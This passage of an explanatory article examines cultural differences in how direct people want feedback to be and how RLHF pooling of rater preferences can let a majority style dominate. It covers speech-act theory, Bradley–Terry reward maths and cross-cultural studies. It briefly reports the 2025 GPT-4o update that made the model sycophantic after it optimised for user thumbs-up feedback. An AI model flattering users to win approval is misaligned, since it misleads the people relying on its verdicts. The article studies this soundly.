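# Cultural differences in preferred directness, and how preference learning should handle raters who systematically disagree

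## Directness, culture and learning from ratings

Companies train AI assistants partly on human raters' judgements of which of two replies is better. Some raters prefer an assistant to name a problem outright, while others prefer to infer it from a softer remark, and part of this difference may be cultural. The usual training methods merge everyone's ratings into one score, so the assistant learns a single way of talking even when groups of raters consistently disagree.

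Suppose a user asks for feedback on a plan for a meal-kit company whose boxes sell for 40 dollars each and cost 46 to make and deliver. One reply is "This plan will fail as it stands, because you lose six dollars on every box." Another is "The menu and the branding are strong, and investors will ask how each box makes money." Both mean that the plan does not work, but only the first states this directly. With the second, the user has to notice that the praise leaves out the finances and work out why.

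### What counts as direct

Philosophers of language describe the difference as a gap between sentence meaning (what the words literally mean) and speaker meaning (what the speaker wants the hearer to understand). *Indirect speech acts* (Searle, 1979) notes that the two differ in hints and insinuations. *Conversing Across Cultures* (Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues, 2003) defines indirectness by the same gap and opens with a case similar to the meal-kit plan, in which a colleague lists the faults of a proposal, shuffles some papers, and adds that its ideas are very interesting.

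A reply is direct when it states its intended meaning literally, and indirect when the reader has to infer a meaning that differs from the literal one or goes beyond it. We can set aside whether a language model intends anything and treat the intended meaning of a chatbot's reply as the verdict a competent reader would take from it.

Some definitions of directness classify utterances as either direct or indirect, and others rank them by how much inference the hearer must do. The graded kind suits feedback better, since a reply can hint at a flaw strongly or faintly, but it can lead people to confuse how plainly a complaint comes across with how much it hurts. In the handbook chapter *Indirectness*, Ruytenbeek (2024) describes this confusion among researchers who ranked complaints by directness. They placed "You are really mean" above "You have ruined my blouse", although only the remark about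 the blouse names the grievance.

Politeness is a poor measure of indirectness. In *Indirectness and politeness in requests*, Blum-Kulka (1987) ran experiments on how Hebrew and English speakers perceive requests and concluded that indirectness does not necessarily imply politeness. Ruytenbeek reviews later studies and finds no positive correlation between the two. A very indirect phrasing can seem less polite because it makes the hearer work too hard. The blunt reply to the meal-kit founder could open with warm thanks and still be direct.

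A direct reply also doesn't have to be short. The two sample replies are about equally long, and either could run to a page. Directness is also separate from expressed uncertainty. "I am about 70% sure that you lose money on each box" is both direct and uncertain. Measurements often don't separate these qualities. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight language models with human advice-givers and found indirect language in 87% of the models' answers and 20% of the people's. But its measure also counts hedging, and suggestions in place of commands, so the 87% doesn't show how often a model left readers to infer its verdict.

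The most important distinction is between indirectness and dishonesty. Both meal-kit replies are honest, but a reply that called the plan excellent would not be. An indirect reply keeps the verdict and leaves the listener to put it into words, while flattery changes the verdict. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter and agree. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, listed a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the changes that may have caused the problem.

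That boundary doesn't always hold, however, because people miss hints. Sanchez-Burks and colleagues gave business students in the United States, China and South Korea a very indirect note summarizing ratings that averaged 3.14 out of 9, and asked them to reconstruct the ratings. The average guess was about 6 in all three countries. The note was an extreme case, since it ended with "Good job!" Still, a founder who misses the hint about investors is left with roughly the same false impression that flattery would have given them.

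### Face and context as hypotheses

One possible reason that groups differ in how much directness they prefer is face, the public self-image that speakers protect in themselves and others. The term comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, and the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on it. In their theory, positive face is the wish for approval and negative face is the wish for freedom from imposition. Criticism threatens positive face. Ruytenbeek contrasts "You did a terrible presentation" with "It's difficult to give a good presentation", which can convey the same judgement while giving the listener an excuse.

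The theory of face does not fully explain cultural differences in directness. If everyone has a face to protect, a difference between groups needs a further explanation, either that one group minds the threat more or that the same sentence threatens one group and not the other. Cheng and colleagues, who apply the theory to chatbots, acknowledge the criticism that it rests on Western, individualistic models of interaction. People also have reasons for being indirect that have little to do with the hearer's face, such as avoiding commitment to what they are saying.

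The other candidate is anthropologist Edward T. Hall's contrast between high-context communication, which relies on what the parties already share, and low-context communication, which puts the meaning into the words. Researchers have classified countries by this contrast, and *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?* (Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon, 2011) reviews how the field has used those classifications. Japan usually counts as high-context, and Germany and the United States as low-context, so the prediction is that Japanese raters will pick the hinting reply more often than German raters.

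It could fail even if Hall was right about conversation between people. High-context communication works because the parties share a history, and a user shares very little history with a chat model. The setting may also matter as much as the country. Sanchez-Burks and colleagues argue that Americans attend less to indirect cues at work than outside it, and feedback on a business plan belongs to work.

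### How ratings become behaviour

Whatever raters' reasons for their choices, those choices shape the assistant through a fairly standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) cite OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), for the procedure's three stages.

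Developers start with a model trained to follow instructions by imitating answers that people wrote. They give it a prompt, such as the request for feedback on the meal-kit plan, and it produces candidate replies. A rater then makes a pairwise comparison by picking the better of two replies to the same prompt. Most people find this much easier than writing an ideal answer, particularly for qualities like tone.

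The comparisons train a reward model. This is typically a language model whose output layer engineers have replaced with one that produces a single number, and training adjusts it until its scores predict what raters choose. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices. If two replies have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(a rater prefers reply 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Inverting the formula gives the gap from the probability: r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P)). The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every reply's reward doesn't change it.

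In the last stage, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy, which is the language model that writes the replies, so that its replies earn more reward. Without restraint the policy tends to drift towards text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

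The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over replies sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely each reply has become. The penalty coefficient β controls how strongly drift is penalised. At the maximum, each reply's probability equals its starting probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A small β therefore magnifies small differences in reward. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, does not use a separate reward model but targets the same optimum, so the same formula applies.

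### Two groups of raters

Now let 60% of the raters belong to group A, whose members choose the direct reply to the founder 80% of the time. The other 40% belong to group B and choose it 30% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and nothing so far ties either group to a country. If everyone rates equally often, the direct reply wins

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60

of all comparisons. A pooled reward, meaning a single score learned from all raters together without regard to who they are, then puts the direct reply ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. That is a modest lead.

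The trained policy exaggerates this 60% preference for the direct reply. If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the direct reply become (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, and the trained policy is direct about 98% of the time. Members of group B, who would choose the hint in 70% of comparisons, almost never see one.

A β of 0.1 is at the mild end of the usual range, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put at 0.01 to 0.1 in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They also prove the general two-reply version of this result. At 0.01, a 51 to 49 split is enough for the policy to give the majority's reply 98% of the time. With no penalty, the same split yields the majority's reply every time, an example that Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language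 Models with RLHF*. They call this extreme outcome preference collapse, and they show that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the two-group example, too, the pooled reward represents the 60/40 split accurately, and the distortion arises when the policy is trained on that reward.

The 98% is the exact optimum for a choice between two replies. Real policies choose among countless replies, and developers can stop training early, though Xiao and colleagues argue that this cannot entirely remove the bias. The result also depends a good deal on the starting model. If it wrote the direct reply only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise that to about 37%, and the model would still usually hint.

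Which style wins depends on the mix of raters. If a is group A's share of the raters, the direct reply wins 0.8a + 0.3(1 − a) of the comparisons, which equals one half when a is 0.4. If group A makes up less than 40% of the raters, the hint wins most of the comparisons.

| Group A's share of raters | Comparisons the direct reply wins | Reward gap | Trained policy is direct (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
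| 80% | 70% | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

When group A's share of the rater pool falls from 50% to 30%, the policy shifts from mostly direct to mostly indirect, even though no rater has changed their mind. A recruiter who hires in one country because wages are lower there could cause such a shift without thinking about style.

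Raters may not prefer direct replies in practice. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three existing preference datasets and found that preferred replies used more indirect language than rejected ones. Their measure of indirectness includes hedging, so the finding may partly reflect a preference for caution, but it gives no reason to expect pooled ratings to favour bluntness.

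### Random error and systematic disagreement

A 60/40 split can come from quite different populations. If every rater were close to indifferent and picked the direct reply with 60% probability, the pooled choices would look the same as in the two-group example, and training would produce the same reward gap and policy. Yet hardly anyone would be worse off. Slocum and colleagues point out that when the variation is random error, favouring the majority filters out the noise, as a vote would.

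Groups A and B disagree systematically, so their disagreement reflects lasting differences between raters and does not average out. Collecting ten times as many ratings would only make the 60% estimate more precise. To tell the two situations apart, we need to know who made each choice and whether the same person would make the same choice again, and a pooled reward doesn't use this information.

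The standard model cannot represent the distinction because, as Liu and colleagues note, it assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. A common refinement multiplies the reward gap by a reliability factor for each rater, so that careless raters count as noisier. This does not help with group B, which leans towards the other reply, because any positive factor leaves every rater leaning towards the same reply and changes only how consistently they choose it. The refined model could fit group B only with a negative factor, which would in effect treat its members as people who can tell which reply is better and tend to pick the worse one.

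Researchers have known about rater disagreement for as long as they have trained language models this way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent. Researchers are less sure how much of the disagreement is systematic. Raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and Slocum and colleagues cite work that attributes much of this to random noise.

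Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, reached a different view using two other datasets, in which several people had rated each pair of replies. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as complexity, length or an ambiguous prompt. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. This is decent evidence against treating dissent as error, but it does not establish lasting differences between people, since a rater with a plausible reason for a choice might not make the same choice again. Directness is also not one of the ten categories.

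In their tests, Bradley–Terry reward models gave pairs that divided raters reward gaps much like those for pairs on which raters agreed, even when the training data kept every rater's label instead of the majority vote. So in the two-group example, a real reward model may well put the direct reply ahead by more than the 0.41 that a 60/40 split warrants.

Much of the evidence on whether culture produces anything like groups A and B is indirect. Surveys and language studies record how people in different countries say they talk, or how they phrase a request or a criticism, usually with no machine involved. Experiments with chatbots, robots and AI-written drafts are more direct because participants react to a machine's wording. Datasets that record raters' backgrounds alongside their choices are more direct still, although they rely on a cultural proxy, a recorded trait such as country of birth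 that stands in for culture. The evidence on what developers should do with a divided pool comes from mathematical results about combining ratings and from training experiments that compare one reward model or policy with several.

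## Surveys and language studies of how people talk

Linguists and psychologists have mostly used two methods to compare how directly people talk. In a discourse-completion task, people read a short scene and write down what they would say. On a self-report scale, they rate how well various statements describe their own way of talking. Researchers have found differences between groups with both methods, but these depend a good deal on the situation, and some are the opposite of what Hall's contrast predicts.

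### Requests on paper

In 1984 a group of linguists began the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which compared how speakers of different languages make requests and apologies. According to Indiana University's *Requests*, they observed speakers from the United States, Australia, England, Canada, Denmark, Germany and Israel. Participants wrote what they would say in everyday scenes, such as borrowing a classmate's notes. The scenes varied in how well the two people knew each other and which had more power.

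The linguists then sorted the requests into three types. *Could You, Perhaps, Pretty Please?* (Tatton, 2008) illustrates them with ways of asking someone to close a window. "Close the window" is direct. "Could you close the window?" is conventionally indirect, because it is literally a question about ability but everyone recognises it as a request. "It's cold in here" is a hint.

Requests in Australian English were less direct than those in American English, Hebrew, Canadian French or Argentinian Spanish. CARLA's *Australian English Requests*, from a language-research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that conventionally indirect requests and hints made up 90% of the Australian total, leaving about 10% for direct requests. In Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish, conventionally indirect requests made up somewhat more than half, according to a blog post for language teachers, *request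 strategies across languages* (2013). The widest gap comes from a 1993 study by Eslamirasekh that used the same kind of task. Tatton reports that Persian speakers in that study made direct requests 70% of the time and North American English speakers 12%.

These results fit Hall's scheme badly. English-speaking countries normally count as low-context, so their speakers should be the ones who state requests explicitly. Eslamirasekh explains the Persian figure by saying that Persian society is less individualistic, so people can assume that others will go along with a request. Other researchers use the same trait, collectivism, to explain why East Asians are supposedly indirect, so it doesn't predict much about how direct a culture will be.

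The figures are also poor evidence about hinting. Blum-Kulka argues that conventional phrasing leaves the hearer less to infer, and "Could you close the window?" leaves almost nothing. In the four studies that Tatton reviewed, native English speakers made direct requests less than 13% of the time and gave real hints even less often. Most of the contrast between English and the other languages is therefore between direct requests and conventional indirect ones, both of which listeners understand at once, whereas the meal-kit founder has to figure out what the remark about investors means.

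Requests also threaten negative face (the wish not to be imposed on), whereas criticism threatens positive face (the wish to be approved of), so someone who always says "could you" when asking for the salt might still criticize a bad plan bluntly.

Raters judge replies they didn't write, so their judgements of wording matter more for predicting their ratings than their own speaking habits do. The evidence suggests that people from different cultures agree more in these judgements than in their habits. Blum-Kulka found that English and Hebrew speakers both consider the conventionally indirect form the most polite way to make a request, even though Hebrew speakers use it less often than Australians do.

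Speakers of different languages may disagree about which wordings are direct. *First order and second order indirectness in Korean and Chinese* (Chen and Wang, 2021) reviews experiments in which native speakers ranked nine types of request by directness. Linguists class a request that contains the verb "ask", such as "I'm asking you to move your car", among the most direct. Hebrew and Korean speakers ranked such requests as more indirect than "You have to move your car". Speakers of Luganda, a Ugandan language, ranked them as even more indirect than hints. A developer who labels replies as direct or indirect and then compares raters across languages could therefore misjudge how direct the replies seem to those raters.

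Finally, people doing these tasks aren't talking to anyone. Tatton suspects that people who have time to think and are writing for a researcher put down what they believe they ought to say. If so, the tasks measure norms better than habits. That may be less of a problem for preference learning than for linguistics, since a rater comparing two replies is also applying a norm.

### Koreans and Americans rate themselves

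Self-report scales come closer to measuring hinting. In *Styles of Language Use* (1997), Holtgraves introduced the 19-statement Conversational Indirectness Scale. Nine statements measure production, or how far people convey their own meaning indirectly. A typical one is "My remarks often have more than one meaning." The other ten measure interpretation, or how far people look for hidden meanings in what others say. Agreeing with one of these, "I don't usually look for deeper meanings in the remarks of others," lowers a person's score.

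Holtgraves gave the scale to American undergraduates and, in translation, to undergraduates in Seoul. The Koreans scored higher on both production and interpretation. High scorers were also more likely to understand certain indirect meanings and did so more quickly, which is some evidence that the scale measures more than self-image.

Comparing countries with self-reports is riskier than comparing individuals, because people tend to judge themselves against those around them. A student who is blunt by the standards of Seoul may report being very direct and still hint more than most Texans, which would hide a real difference. Stereotypes could also create differences that aren't there. Pizziconi, in *Stereotyping Communicative Styles in and out of the Language and Culture Classroom*, cites a survey of seventy native speakers of Japanese, up to 77% of whom agreed that spoken Japanese is vague.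 People who believe this about their language could easily describe themselves to match. Pizziconi also cites research on meetings between Japanese and American speakers, who sometimes described stereotypical patterns afterwards that the researcher could not find in the conversations.

### At work and outside it

Sanchez-Burks and colleagues ran four studies testing whether the gap in directness between East and West depends on the setting. They expected it to be wider at work because of what they call Protestant relational ideology, an American norm that concern for relationships and feelings does not belong in the workplace. They trace the norm to the Calvinist Protestants of the 17th and 18th centuries. On this theory, Americans can read and use hints as well as anyone but largely stop doing so at work.

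In Study 1, 55 American, 59 Chinese and 47 Korean business students read the "Good job!" note and guessed the ratings behind it. Some read the note as a performance evaluation whose original form had gone missing. Others read the same words as one friend telling another the results of a personality test. A higher guess means the reader missed more of the criticism.

Americans guessed higher in the work version than in the personality-test version, while the Chinese and Korean guesses hardly changed. The researchers count this as support for their theory, but it is weak support because the American shift was not reliably larger than the others (p = 0.14 for a difference between countries). They also found no significant gap between Americans and East Asians in either setting. The Chinese students' guesses were, if anything, slightly further from the truth than the Americans'. An American had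 written the note, and the researchers suggest that phrases such as "frankly" and "good job" may have lost some of their meaning in translation.

In Study 2, other business students (35 American, 58 Korean and 59 Chinese) filled in Holtgraves's scale in their own languages. Some answered about a person they dealt with only at work and others about a person they saw only outside it. Americans described themselves as less indirect at work than either Asian group did, but the groups did not differ outside work. Koreans described themselves as more indirect at work than outside it, which the researchers had not predicted. The American sample is small, with only about 17 people answering each version.

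The pattern was the same in Study 3, which repeated the design with 82 American and 137 East Asian undergraduates at one university on the US West Coast. The East Asian students had lived in the United States for less than five years, and everyone answered in English.

| Study and measure | Group | At work | Outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: guess at ratings that really averaged 3.14 | Americans | 6.24 | 5.86 |
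| | Chinese | 6.44 | 6.38 |
| | Koreans | 6.00 | 6.26 |
| Study 3: self-rated indirectness, from 1 to 7 | Americans | 2.94 | 3.72 |
| | East Asians | 3.74 | 3.61 |

The 0.8-point gap at work is a real difference between averages, but the two groups overlap a lot. If the two versions of the survey went to equal halves of each group, the published test results imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for individual scores, which makes the gap about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen East Asian student would score as more indirect than a randomly chosen American about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

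Study 3 also tested whether collectivism explains the results. East Asians scored higher on a collectivism questionnaire, and the overall difference in indirectness was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for it. The contrast between work and other settings remained. But the correlation between collectivism and indirectness was only 0.13, so one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Collectivism may explain some of the average difference between groups, but it would be almost useless for guessing how indirect a particular person is.

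These comparisons can't rule out that the samples differ in something other than culture. East Asians may, for instance, be more likely to work with relatives and close friends, in which case "a person from work" means something different in Seoul than in Chicago. To avoid this problem, Sanchez-Burks and colleagues ran Study 4 in one country, sending the scale to bilingual employees of two American-owned companies in Thailand and randomly assigning them to receive it in Thai or English. Those who answered in English reported less indirectness at work than outside it, as Americans had, while those who answered in Thai reported the same level in both settings.

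The Thai result suggests that people in one country, at the same employers, can look more or less "American" depending on the language of the questionnaire. A bilingual rater in Bangkok might therefore show different preferences when judging replies in English than in Thai. However, 83% of the employees who received the Thai version returned it, compared with 54% for the English version, and those who chose to complete the English version may have differed from those who did not.

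Together, the three self-report studies are fairly good evidence that Americans *describe* themselves as unusually direct at work. Study 1 is the only one of the four in which people had to interpret a message, and it found no difference between East and West. Interpretation matters more when an assistant gives feedback on a business plan, and nothing in Study 1 suggests that Chinese or Korean users would pick up on an implied judgment that Americans would miss.

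### Samples that showed no difference

Berrios, Hu and Vaid (2025) also used Holtgraves's scale in *Choosing One's Words*, but found no significant difference between the overall scores of 56 native English speakers and 32 native Korean speakers at Texas A&M University. The ethics approval for the research dates from January 2004, so the answers may be much older than the article.

This null result has several possible explanations. The Korean students had spent an average of 4.4 years in the United States and answered in English, which could have shifted their answers towards American norms, as it apparently did in Thailand. They were also about eight years older than the Americans on average. With samples this small, the study would have missed a true difference of half a standard deviation about 40% of the time. The scale also did not mention work, and Sanchez-Burks and colleagues found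 no difference outside work either, so the two results may not conflict.

Berrios and colleagues also describe a 2004 study in which Hara and Kim found no significant difference in indirectness between Asian and European American students at the University of Hawaii. Indirectness did vary with self-construal, the way people think of themselves in relation to others. Students who saw themselves mainly as members of relationships and groups reported speaking more indirectly, and those who saw themselves as independent individuals reported speaking less indirectly. According to Pizziconi, William Gudykunst and colleagues similarly claimed in 1996 that self-construal and personal values predict high-context or low-context communication better than nationality does.

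For a developer sorting raters into groups, this finding is more useful than any average difference between countries. If self-construal explains most of the variation in indirectness, a short questionnaire would separate people who like hints from people who don't better than a nationality field would. But both measures come from self-ratings, and people who think of themselves as considerate may give agreeable answers to both sets of questions. That would produce some correlation even if their speech did not differ.

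### Korean and Chinese evaluations compared

Korea and China usually fall on the same side of an East–West comparison, and Sanchez-Burks and colleagues found no significant differences between their Korean and Chinese samples. Chen and Wang compared the two more closely by studying evaluations, which resemble feedback more than requests do. They gave 45 Korean and 44 Chinese students eight scenes in which someone asks for an opinion or asks how things are going, on subjects including a boring conference, a date's appearance and a tutee's work. Coders counted an answer as direct if it contained an evaluative word such as "boring" or plainly agreed or disagreed, and counted an answer like "You know, conferences!" as indirect.

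The Korean and Chinese students adjusted differently to social distance. The Korean students gave 42 indirect evaluations to people they had just met, 71 to acquaintances and 69 to friends, while the Chinese students gave 30, 19 and 49. Acquaintances therefore received the most indirect evaluations from the Koreans and the fewest from the Chinese. The researchers estimated that social distance accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in either group, and students within each country varied a great deal.

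In group interviews, five Korean and seven Chinese exchange students explained what directness meant to them. Both groups recognised hinting as an option, but they judged directness differently. The Korean students considered it rash to be direct with someone they had just met and selfish to be too blunt with an acquaintance. The Chinese students thought directness showed sincerity and that being indirect with an acquaintance came across as slick.

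The Korean interviewees felt that remarks to strangers were the most indirect, although the coders had found fewer hints in them than in remarks to acquaintances. Korean speakers use more honorifics, word forms that mark respect, with people they don't know. So if an assistant states a criticism outright in honorific Korean, some users might still hear it as indirect. Raters who seem to prefer indirect replies in Korean may partly be responding to the level of formality.

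Where a chatbot would fall on this scale of distance is unclear. It could be a stranger, since the user knows nothing about it as a person, or something closer to an acquaintance after months of daily use. The question also matters outside East Asia. *A contrastive study of conventional indirectness in Spanish* found that speakers in both Spain and Uruguay make more indirect requests to people they know less well, though Uruguayans sound more tentative than Spaniards.

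Liu and You (2019), cited by Chen and Wang, examined students' reviews of each other's homework and found that native English speakers were more inclined to soften their criticism, while Chinese learners of English preferred to play down their own abilities. A policy of softening criticism for Chinese users but not for English speakers would have reversed the pattern in this group.

### Problems with Hall's categories

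Results like these are evidence against using the high-context and low-context labels to predict what raters will prefer. Korea and China normally get the same label, but their students showed nearly opposite patterns. Kittler and colleagues judged the evidence for such country labels inadequate and the findings inconsistent.

The findings are mixed even for Japan. Pizziconi cites a 1985 study of persuasion by Neuliep and Hazelton, in which Japanese participants were as likely as Americans, or more likely, to choose a direct request, depending on the situation. In a 1996 experiment by Miyamoto-Tanaka and Bell, Japanese students' messages were no more equivocal than American students'. The judges also did not find messages ambiguous when the speaker or addressee was left out. Japanese grammar allows these omissions, which commentators often cite as a reason for the language's supposed vagueness.

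Pizziconi accepts that Japanese has an indirect style, which native and foreign speakers both perceive and many people in Japan recognise and use. But Pizziconi objects to treating this style as *the* Japanese style when it is one among several. Most descriptions are of standard Tokyo Japanese, for example, and some of Pizziconi's informants regard the Osaka variety as considerably more direct and often blunt. Pizziconi adds that a judgement of indirectness always depends on what the observer expected. Much of the literature compares Japanese with American English, so it may partly record how Japanese sounds to Americans.

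Hall's contrast may still be useful for describing a particular conversation, but it is much less reliable as a fixed property of a country. A developer who inferred raters' preferred style of reply from their nationality would be using it in that second way.

### From talking to being told

If the most favourable number in this literature, the gap at work in Sanchez-Burks and colleagues' Study 3, carried over completely to ratings, everyone whose self-rated indirectness was below the midpoint between the two group averages would pick the direct reply, and everyone above it would pick the hint. About 63% of the Americans and 37% of the East Asians would then choose the direct reply, compared with 80% and 30% in the two-group example. This would still be systematic disagreement, and training on a pooled reward could still ignore the smaller group. But more than a third of each group would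 side with the other group's majority, so a policy that served each group its own majority's style would get the style wrong for them.

The assumption is doubtful because the scale measures how people speak and listen, not what they would like to hear. Even the scores for speaking (production) and listening (interpretation) aren't always closely related. They correlated at 0.81 in Sanchez-Burks and colleagues' Study 2, but Berrios and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 among native English speakers and only 0.12 among Koreans, which was not significant. Their English speakers reported looking for hidden meanings in other people's remarks (4.63 out of 7) more than putting them into their own (3.53).

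People's reasons for hinting also may not apply to a machine. When Chen and Wang asked students how they would talk about the boring conference, several worried that their hotel roommate might know the organisers and report them. That is a good reason for a speaker to be vague, but it doesn't give the listener a reason to want vagueness. A student who tells a roommate that the conference was "all right" might still want software to state plainly what is wrong with an essay.

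Another limitation is that nearly all the participants were students, many of them in business schools, and the Thai employees worked for large multinational companies. Paid raters may be older, less educated or more used to reading chatbot text. None of the participants chose between two chatbot replies, and their answers about colleagues, friends and roommates cannot show which reply they would have picked.

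## Experiments with chatbots, robots and AI-written drafts

Some researchers have varied how directly a machine talks and compared how people from different countries react. But each team defines directness differently, and hardly any of the replies they tested contain bad news like the verdict on the meal-kit plan.

### Robots that give advice

The early experiments used robots. In *Effects of communication style and culture on ability to accept recommendations from robots* (Rau, Li and Li, 2009), robots made recommendations explicitly or implicitly to Chinese and German participants. The Chinese participants were more willing than the Germans to accept the implicit ones. *When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010) studied Chinese and American participants who made decisions with a robot. People were more likely to change their minds when the robot followed their own culture's norm,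 which the researchers took to be implicit communication for the Chinese and explicit for the Americans.

These results fit Hall's contrast better than most of the survey evidence does. But they measure whether people took the advice, and someone can resent a blunt warning and still act on it. Wang and colleagues also found that the Chinese participants had a more negative attitude to robots and relied less on the robot's advice as a result. Comparing how often each nationality followed the robot would therefore mix attitudes to robots with attitudes to style, so comparing the two styles within each nationality is safer.

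In *Explicit, Neutral, or Implicit*, Sanoubari and Young showed Indian and American viewers a short video of three humanoid robots interacting and asked how suitable the robots were for a range of tasks. They report a link between viewers' culture and the style they preferred for one task, caring for older adults. Because the study covered several tasks, this link could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing among versions of a reply

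Miehle, Yoshino and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural Communication Idiosyncrasies in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people a task much closer to a rater's job. They asked 65 Germans and 46 Japanese to imagine caring for a father who doesn't drink enough, and to choose among videos of an animated agent giving different versions of the same reply. The agent spoke English, with German or Japanese subtitles. Four of the choices included both direct versions, such as "Offer him tea instead of water", and indirect ones, such as "Offering tea instead of water can help".

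On average, the Germans chose a direct version 1.89 times out of four and the Japanese 1.17 times, or 47% against 29%. The gap is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, close to the one Sanchez-Burks and colleagues found for work settings in their Study 3. It is in the direction expected from Hall's contrast and is unlikely to be due to chance. But both groups chose the indirect version more often than the direct one. Under the assumptions of the two-group example, a policy that learned from the Germans alone would still use the indirect version about three-quarters of the time.

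The researchers had drawn three other predictions from the same models of German and Japanese culture, and all three failed. They expected the Japanese to prefer encouragement that appealed to the family ("You're really a big help for your family!"), but 66% of the Germans chose it and only 43% of the Japanese. They expected Germans to want more background information, but both groups wanted it about equally. They also expected the groups to prefer different styles of argument, but found no significant difference. The theory correctly predicted the difference in directness, but it is a poor guide to people's other preferences.

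"Offering tea instead of water can help" is also only slightly indirect. The listener can infer the recommendation with almost no effort, and neither version criticises anyone. The imperative was most of what the Japanese participants avoided.

The same group of researchers then ran a larger study in five European countries. Miehle, Minker and Ultes, in *What Causes the Differences in Communication Styles?* (2018), recruited 339 people from Germany, Russia, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom through a paid survey service. Participants read three dialogues in their own language with a digital agent called Kristina. At each turn, they chose among four versions of Kristina's reply, which combined directness with what the researchers call elaborateness, meaning the amount of additional information. When the user asks about today's weather, the four versions are:

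| | Elaborate | Concise |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "It will be cloudy mostly and it might rain during the afternoon." | "It will rain." |
| Indirect | "I would propose to take an umbrella", followed by a recommendation of a scarf and gloves | "You should take an umbrella." |

The indirect versions here give advice that implies the forecast. They count as indirect because the user has to work out that rain is coming, but they also leave out some of what the user asked for. Someone who prefers "It will be cloudy mostly" to a tip about umbrellas may just want to know the weather, and would not necessarily prefer a blunt verdict on a business plan to a tactful one.

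Participants chose a direct version 67% of the time. Adding up the choices for each country gives shares between 65% and 68%, and Miehle and colleagues found no significant national differences in directness, though they did find some in elaborateness. Kristina's role in a dialogue affected directness more than participants' nationality did.

| | Chose a direct version | Chose an elaborate version |
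|---|---|---|
| **Country** | | |
| Germany | 65% | 68% |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 73% |
| Poland | 68% | 71% |
| Russia | 67% | 73% |
| Spain | 67% | 82% |
| **Kristina's role** | | |
| Companion making small talk | 74% | 73% |
| Expert on bathing a baby | 51% | 86% |
| Assistant reporting on a patient's sleep | 70% | 66% |

With about 800 choices from each country, the study could have missed a national difference of a few percentage points, but it would very probably have detected one as large as the 18-point gap between the Germans and the Japanese in the earlier experiment. The researchers regard the five countries as similar in communication style, so the result doesn't rule out larger gaps elsewhere. It does count against building finer national stereotypes into a chatbot, such as the blunt German and the tactful Briton.

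The 23-point range between roles is harder to interpret, because each role had its own topic and its own small set of replies. The expert dialogue contributed only three, so one awkward direct version could have lowered its average. Still, the situation clearly matters. Germans chose direct versions 47% of the time when the subject was a father's drinking and 65% of the time across Kristina's three dialogues. This 18-point difference within one nationality is as large as the gap between nationalities in the first study, although the two German samples and the methods also differed.

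The differences in elaborateness matter for directness too, because a rater who compares two replies reacts to everything about them. The Spanish participants chose the direct, concise version 88 times and the indirect, elaborate one 212 times. If a dataset always paired a short direct reply with a longer indirect one, then under a Bradley–Terry model the direct reply would win 88/(88 + 212), or 29%, of their comparisons. For the Germans, the figure would be 148/(148 + 165), or 47%. A developer who saw this 18-point gap might conclude that Spaniards dislike directness, even though the Spanish participants chose direct versions slightly more often than the Germans overall and mainly wanted more detail.

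### Emails with and without an AI draft

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent cross-cultural experiment, which analysed emails by 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time workers. Each person wrote three emails to an imagined supervisor in their own language, one asking for leave at short notice, one disagreeing with the supervisor's plan, and one refusing a new project. Participants wrote the first email unaided. For the other two, they could click a button to get an AI-written draft, which they could edit or ignore. The draft was in a high-context style for one email and a low-context style for the other.

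The researchers scored the emails by counting markers of a high-context style per 100 words. These included signs of indirectness, such as hedges and implied refusals, and ways of softening an imposition, such as apologies, thanks and deference. In the unaided emails, the Japanese workers scored significantly higher than the Americans (p < 0.001).

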